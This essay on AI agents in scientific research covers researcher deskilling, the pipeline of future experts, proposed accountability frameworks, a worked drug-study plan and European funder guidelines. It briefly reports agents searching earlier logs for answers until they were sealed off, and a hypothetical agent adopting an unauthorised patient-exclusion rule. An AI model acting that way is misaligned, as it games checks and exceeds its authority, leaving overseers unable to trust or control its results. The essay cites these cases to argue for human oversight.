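People may at least notice that they are learning less. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with the assistant rated their own learning lower than those without it did, and some said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the details. But they said so only after finishing the task and taking a quiz that exposed what they didn't know, and few scientists ever take such a quiz.

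### Where the next experts will come from

Most scientists learn their trade as apprentices. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* describes the doctorate as one of the main ways a discipline reproduces itself, because students do useful work while they learn to recognise a good question or a result that isn't ready to publish. This work is part of the reason senior researchers can spend time training them. Much of the work, such as cleaning data and running the first analyses, is also what AI agents do best.

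One mathematician in Brandenberger and colleagues' survey wrote their first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could probably do them now. The older student could reasonably use it to save time, but the younger one would miss out on a project and a mentor. Another respondent worried about a university administrator choosing between hiring a postdoc and paying for AI at a twentieth of the cost.

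So far, there is little sign that senior researchers are giving up human research assistants. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, examined the acknowledgments in 11,718 economics papers issued by the US National Bureau of Economic Research since 2018. The share with a research assistant in the acknowledgments fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after. Outside the series on statistical methods, the decline was not concentrated where authors disclosed using AI, so something else may be responsible. Within that series, only two of the 28 papers from 2026 acknowledged an assistant, while eight disclosed AI use. But that is a very small sample, and Wallsten picked out the series after looking at all the others. Papers also come out long after the work behind them, so any effect of the latest AI agents would not show yet. Wallsten used AI rather than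 a human assistant for this study, with Claude carrying it out under his direction and ChatGPT replicating it.

The supply of experts could also shrink because young people choose to leave. In Brandenberger and colleagues' survey, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's mass release of results in October, so the figure might be higher today.

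That number is easy to overinterpret. The question asked only whether the probability had gone down, so a student who went from 95 to 90 percent counts the same as one who has already applied for a job at a bank. The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. Respondents also gave reasons for leaving that have nothing to do with lost skills, including worries about research funding and about someone solving their problem overnight with a single prompt. A few were hopeful, including one who expected the pressure to publish constantly to ease once a new result no longer proves much about its author.

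Still, a modest fall in the number of people who stay would matter, because universities can't replace them quickly. Junior scientists in Hao and colleagues' data took seven to nine years to become leaders of research projects. If fewer people start now, or if they start but never learn to check an analysis, the effects may not be noticed until the mid-2030s, when today's senior researchers have begun to retire.

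The incentives also work against students who want to learn to do research without AI. One doctoral student in the survey avoids AI because they believe that handing over the thinking at this stage would damage their ability to solve problems. Other students use it, publish more and may look better to a hiring committee. Another respondent's adviser expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less time to learn without it. Departments that hire by counting papers will tend to pass over people who took the time to learn the skills needed to check AI's work.

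## Which working practices give people real control?

Universities and funders could reward the skills that researchers need to check AI's work, but first they have to decide which tasks people should keep. Heidari and Mohseni propose a test for deciding this, and in 2026 several other groups published designs for dividing the work between people and AI. Hardly anyone has tried these designs in real research, so the main argument for them is what goes wrong without them.

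### A test for handing over a task

The test has two parts. First, scientists may give a task to AI only if their community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and will keep the skills to do so. Second, judgments about which questions matter and what findings mean must stay with people who are accountable for those judgments.

The overnight drug study fails both, because nobody on the team could have defended dropping the patients with fewer than two blood tests, and the agent decided what the results meant. Letting the agent search for references would have passed, as long as the lead researcher read the papers her argument depended on.

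The table sets out Heidari and Mohseni's recommendations for each stage, with examples of how a colleague or editor could check them.

| Stage | What AI may do | What a named person must do | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | Choose one, give reasons, and read the work it depends on | Ask for the reasons on a grant panel |
| Choosing the method | Propose methods and criticise the team's choice | Understand the method well enough to judge whether it fits | Question the choice at a talk |
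| Carrying out the study | Tasks that contribute little to understanding | Stay involved in the tasks that produce understanding | Ask how the result came about |
| Validating the result | Rerun analyses, generate test cases, fix routine bugs | Understand any correction that changes a result | Ask what went wrong and why the fix is right |
| Interpreting it | Offer alternative readings | Make the final judgment and answer for each conclusion | Have the author defend it without AI |
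| Writing | Expand and polish an argument, give feedback | Work out the argument first, and be able to defend every claim AI adds | Pick a sentence and ask the author to defend it |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references; replicate results | Grasp the central argument and answer for the recommendation | The editor asks the reviewer to explain it |
| Supervision | Help students where the supervisor allows it | Judge when a student is competent | Watch the student work without AI |

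A field can change these defaults if its own practice passes the test. Fields differ most in how much of a study AI can carry out. In a systematic review, researchers gain most of their understanding by combining the studies, so AI can find and screen them. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so replacing her with AI would change the research.

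Heidari and Mohseni allow the most delegation in validation because they assume that the researchers already understand the work they are validating. If an agent also did the work, the team may end up with a verified finding that nobody understands.

The first part of the test is hard to apply to a single study because it concerns what the whole community can do. Epidemiology suffers no noticeable harm if one team lets an agent choose its statistical methods, but it might if a thousand teams do so, each assuming that others are maintaining the skills. A university or funder can notice this more easily than a team can.

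### Rules that somebody can check

Researchers would be wise to interpret their own results before asking AI to, since people who see the AI's answer first tend to stick with it. But editors can't tell whether an author did this. Heidari and Mohseni therefore recommend this order as good practice but would require it only in courses, examinations and supervised training, where a teacher can watch. Elsewhere they would ask whether the author can answer for the work without AI. They also want each paper to separate the references its authors have read and understood from those they only skimmed. An author who claims to have read an unread paper risks being found out, because anyone can ask about it.

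The European Research Council (ERC), Europe's main funder of basic research, has taken the other approach. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to have AI assess a proposal or to use an AI summary in place of reading it in full. The ban applies even to a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer and shares no data. The rule is sensible, but the ERC can't see whether reviewers working at home follow it. A panel chair would probably learn more about whether a reviewer had read a proposal by asking them to explain its method.

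Better records could also help. In October, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to improve how it records AI use by outside experts who evaluate projects for EU funding, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026). But if these records rely on what experts report, they will have the same weakness as authors' disclosure statements.

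Asking people to defend their work is a less reliable test of understanding when they can answer in writing. Heidari and Mohseni count written replies to reviewers among the places where science already tests understanding, but an author can have AI write those replies. Only live questioning avoids this, and most papers never face any. A researcher could also have AI coach her before a talk, but Heidari and Mohseni would not object, since they accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help.

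Heidari and Mohseni's log of their own AI use partly shows how the recommendations work in practice. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline, the stage-by-stage recommendations and the first draft without AI. Claude later added about 120 works to her list of 18 papers, and she used its synopses and the abstracts to decide what to read. Claude also drafted several revisions and whole sections from points that she and Mohseni supplied, and the two of them edited its drafts. She presented the paper at a departmental lunch and revised it in response to the questions. This is one paper by two people who believe in the method, so it is a demonstration at best, but readers can learn far more from the log than from a bare statement that Claude was used.

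### Who does the work and who decides

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, separate doing a piece of work from having the authority to act on it. Their 9A framework has nine headings in three layers:

- **Organisation:** which activities the research needs, which actor performs each one, and who has authority over the decisions that follow.
- **Coordination:** what information each participant needs (awareness), how people and agents examine and resolve contributions (accountability), and when to change the arrangement (adaptability).
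- **Evaluation:** what the system achieves and at what cost (achievement), whether the arrangement caused this (attribution), and how good the evidence is (assurance).

Filling in the organisation layer would have exposed the worst problem in the drug study on Monday afternoon. The team would have had to list "excluding patients" as an activity, name the agent as the actor, and state who had authority to approve an exclusion. Nobody had that authority, and the agent proposed and adopted the rule without anyone deciding that it could.

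Systems with several agents can hide the same gap. A developer may call one agent the "critic" but give it no power to stop the work when it finds a fault. Conversely, an agent without formal authority can shape a decision by choosing which options a person sees, for example by ranking the four hundred pairs of drugs and diseases.

In the coordination layer, somebody has to accept, reject or defer every proposal and record the reason. If the statistician had doubts about the blood tests, her objection would stay on the list until someone dealt with it. Zheng and colleagues would let a team loosen its approval rules as an agent proves reliable and tighten them after repeated failures.

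King wants a responsibility map for AI scientists that starts from the duties and names who authorises, monitors, suspends, verifies, investigates and reports, on the principle that responsibility follows control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to software, where organisations often blame whichever engineer approved an action or was on call, even if that person had no time or power to stop it. It suggests moving the responsibility to whoever already has the controls. For the junior colleague who had until noon to look over the manuscript, the principle means either giving her the logs and a veto or taking her name off the check.

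The same work suggests a test that a research team could run in ten minutes. Each member separately names who can explain a given action and who could have stopped it at each stage. If their answers differ, the team doesn't have a shared understanding of who has control, whatever its documents contain.

Two other proposals assign people to individual parts of a paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes standards that specify which person verifies each AI contribution. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) defines R(g) as the set of identifiable researchers who take responsibility for presenting claim g as warranted, and requires at least one such researcher for every claim presented as warranted. It allows AI to replace everyone who carries out the tasks, but still requires a human researcher to direct the work and examine the evidence. Checking R(g)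 is a useful way to find claims that no one takes responsibility for. In the overnight manuscript, R(g) was empty for nearly every claim until the lead researcher signed, and the lead researcher hadn't checked any of those claims.

Most of these practices have been proposed but not put into use. Zheng and colleagues say nobody has tested their framework in real scientific settings, though they have published an open-source workflow that follows it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research on organisational accountability for agents as thin and recent. Some parts are in use. For example, AutoResearchClaw can pause at checkpoints where a person decides whether to proceed, and the ERC's rules are in force. But nobody has shown that one arrangement produces better science than another. To test this, Zheng and colleagues propose running the same model on the same tasks with and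 without, say, an independent critic, and giving both versions the same total computing budget so that extra computation can't explain any difference.

### The drug study, planned again

Suppose the epidemiologists start over with the same agent and the same two million records. The numbers are invented, but a real team could substitute its own.

The hospital's data manager puts the kidney diagnoses and test results in a separate file and releases them only after the lead researcher and the statistician have signed and dated an analysis plan. Telling the agent not to look at them would be weaker protection. ARIA's agents searched earlier logs for answers until the agency sealed the logs off.

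While the outcomes are locked away, the agent cleans the remaining data and counts how many people in each group have had a blood test. Doctors have tested 65 percent of the people taking the drug and 50 percent of the others. The statistician calculates that if the drug is harmless and 5 percent of each group has kidney disease, doctors will have found it in 3.25 percent of the first group and 2.5 percent of the second. The difference in testing alone would make the disease look 30 percent more common among people taking the drug.

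The team now knows about the problem before anyone has a result to defend. They write into the plan that the main comparison will be with people taking a different heartburn drug, whom doctors test about as often. They also simulate a set of diagnoses in which the drug has no effect but testing differs as it does in the real records, and have the agent analyze it as a practice run. If the agent reports a link, they fix the analysis before applying it to the real outcomes.

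A person doesn't have to approve every step. The European Commission's May 2026 guidelines on AI in research note that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. The team picks four points where the run stops:

- **Before the outcomes are available:** the lead researcher and the statistician sign the plan.
- **When an exclusion rule removes more than 1 percent of patients (20,000 people):** the lead researcher approves or rejects it.
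- **When the agent wants to depart from the plan:** the statistician decides, and the paper reports the change.
- **Before submission:** the lead researcher writes the conclusion herself, and any of the three can veto the paper.

The agent may run any number of other analyses, as long as the paper labels them exploratory. The team keeps a log of them all, including those the agent dropped. It also records the model's name and version, the date of access, the instructions and the settings. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* says papers should specify these details. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), from a German physics community, treats prompts and configurations as research output that should be managed like other research data.

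The finished manuscript makes 120 factual claims, and its conclusion depends on 12 of them, including the definition of kidney disease and the main estimate. The team has set aside 70 hours.

| Task | Who | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan and run the trial on made-up diagnoses | Lead researcher and statistician | 20 |
| Decide on exclusions and departures from the plan | Lead researcher and statistician | 4 |
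| Check all 12 claims that the conclusion depends on, two hours each | Statistician | 24 |
| Check 20 of the other 108 at random, half an hour each | Junior colleague | 10 |
| Read the log of analyses that the agent tried and dropped | Statistician | 6 |
| Prepare for and hold a defence without AI, two hours each | All three | 6 |

The random checks mainly help the team estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. For the defence, an epidemiologist from another department questions the three of them for an hour with their laptops closed. If the lead researcher can't explain why the comparison group changed, the team holds the paper until she can.

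None of this guarantees a true result. If the other heartburn drug also harms the kidneys, the comparison would hide a real danger. But the team chose that comparison, knows its weakness, and can report it in the paper.

### What happens when someone cuts the hours

Suppose each of the 12 claims independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Without checking, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.95¹²). If a careful two-hour check catches four out of five errors, the chance that at least one error remains falls to 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²).

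Now suppose the grant report is due and the statistician has six hours instead of 24. She can check three of the 12 claims properly or spend half an hour on each. Suppose a quick check catches one error in five, about what the researchers without AI managed in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. Either way, the chance that at least one error survives is about 39 percent. Six hours of checking lowers that risk by 7 percentage points, while the full 24 hours would have lowered it by 35, so a quarter of the work brings about a fifth of the benefit. The catch rate assumed for careful checks is probably too high, since the people in that experiment had most of a day and caught a much smaller share of errors.

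The paper would look the same after six hours of checking as after 24. If she spent only half an hour on each of the 12 claims, the authors could still truthfully write that they had checked every claim behind the conclusion.

Pressure to publish more often has the same effect. If the three each reserve ten hours a week, they have 30 hours between them, enough for one 70-hour study about every two and a third weeks. If the head of department wants a paper a week, each paper gets 30 hours. The plan, the decisions and the defence take all 30, leaving no time to check the claims or read the log.

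The team therefore needs to limit the agent as well as itself, for example with a rule that no new study starts until the previous one has had its 70 hours. An outsider could check this from the dates in the logs.

### Examinations, mentoring and grants

A team can't easily keep to such a limit while its rivals publish every week. Heidari and Mohseni accept that individual researchers can't maintain these practices if institutions keep rewarding speed and volume, so they direct much of their programme at universities and funders.

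One proposal is for doctoral programmes to test whether students can do the core tasks of their field, instead of policing whether they used AI. A student might analyse an unfamiliar dataset live, defend her choice of methods aloud, or criticise a paper she has never seen. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* takes the more traditional position that AI should not generate an entire thesis. Examiners would struggle to enforce that from the text alone, but a live examination would expose a student who couldn't explain her own chapters.

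A department that examined 20 candidates a year this way, with three examiners spending half a day on each, would need about 240 hours of senior staff time, or six working weeks. Universities would also have to give credit for mentoring. Heidari and Mohseni would judge mentoring by former students' independent papers, later jobs and letters, because a supervisor can use AI to inflate the number of co-authored papers. They also want more credit for review articles, textbooks and work that explains results AI has found, and would judge researchers on a few works they choose themselves.

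Training in the tools matters too. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey in which 58 percent of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, but only 27 percent thought they had adequate training. The article also calls for "speed bumps", or time to discuss what AI should do in science before everyone adopts it.

Heidari and Mohseni want funders to require an AI-use plan, modelled on the data management plans that many already ask for. Applicants would state which stages will use AI and how the team will continue to understand and direct the work. Applicants could easily end up copying the same paragraph from one proposal to the next. The plan would be more useful if it included hours, as the drug team's does, and if the funder later asked to see the logs of one study.

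Funders disagree on how much to ask applicants about AI use. The Humboldt Foundation doesn't require applicants to declare it, and considers detecting it neither useful nor feasible (*The use of generative AI*, 2025). The foundation selects people more than projects, and asks hosts how they came into contact with the applicant and the proposal, which is a reasonable way to learn about a person's own contribution. The foundation also reported that AI couldn't write a convincing proposal on its own in its tests, but those tests are at least a year old. In Britain, UKRI is changing how it assesses grants, partly in response to generative AI.

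### The Living Guidelines and shared models

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) is the broadest official guidance in Europe. The fourth edition came out in October, and the Commission calls it the most comprehensive update since the first version in 2024. According to the Commission's *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), it adds guidance on agents and more detail on peer review and proposal evaluation.

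Under the guidelines, researchers should consider whether AI is the right tool for a task, protect confidential material, and be open about their use of AI. Users and their institutions remain accountable. Including institutions improves on most authorship rules, because a university that buys an agent for its staff but gives them no time to check its work deserves some of the blame for the errors.

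The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission describes them as applying current expectations to a world with more AI, without adding new requirements. They will help someone who already meant to check an agent's work, but they won't give that person more time to do it.

In the third edition, from May, the European Commission asked research organisations to train staff at all career levels and, where possible and necessary, to run AI tools that they govern themselves. It also asked funders to have applicants explain the role of generative AI in their proposed research, which is close to asking for an AI-use plan.

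A model under a university's own control would make the drug team's plan easier to carry out. Patient records could stay inside the hospital's network, and the team could keep the exact version of the model it used. Such a model would also fit Heidari and Mohseni's call for open or publicly governed models. But somebody has to pay for the computers and security staff, and the university may end up with a weaker model than its researchers could rent, in which case some researchers will use the rented one anyway.

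### Who pays, and who can opt out

Junior researchers carry much of the burden, because they can't wait ten years for hiring committees to stop counting papers. Senior researchers would have to spend more time examining and mentoring, and funders would get fewer studies for their money. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that more AI-generated research will require more human experts, and small universities have the fewest to spare.

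Records and reviews also cost money, and they aren't always worth it. Zheng and colleagues suggest using AI for simple assistance or mostly autonomous work on tasks that are limited, low-risk and easy to verify. Seventy hours of procedure are much better spent on a claim that could make thousands of patients stop taking a drug than on reformatting a bibliography.

AI companies can ignore nearly all of this, since they don't depend on grants or doctoral examinations. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this makes their recommendations helpful but not sufficient. They hope the principle will at least give people a standard for judging what companies do.

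The drug team also depends on the company that supplies its agent. If the supplier hides the agent's intermediate steps, the statistician has no log of dropped analyses to read. If it updates the model partway through the study, the results of the trial on made-up diagnoses no longer apply to the agent in use. As customers, universities could refuse to buy agents unless they export complete logs and let users stay on one version. One university would probably fail to get these terms, but a large group of universities, or a funder that made them a condition of its grants, might succeed.
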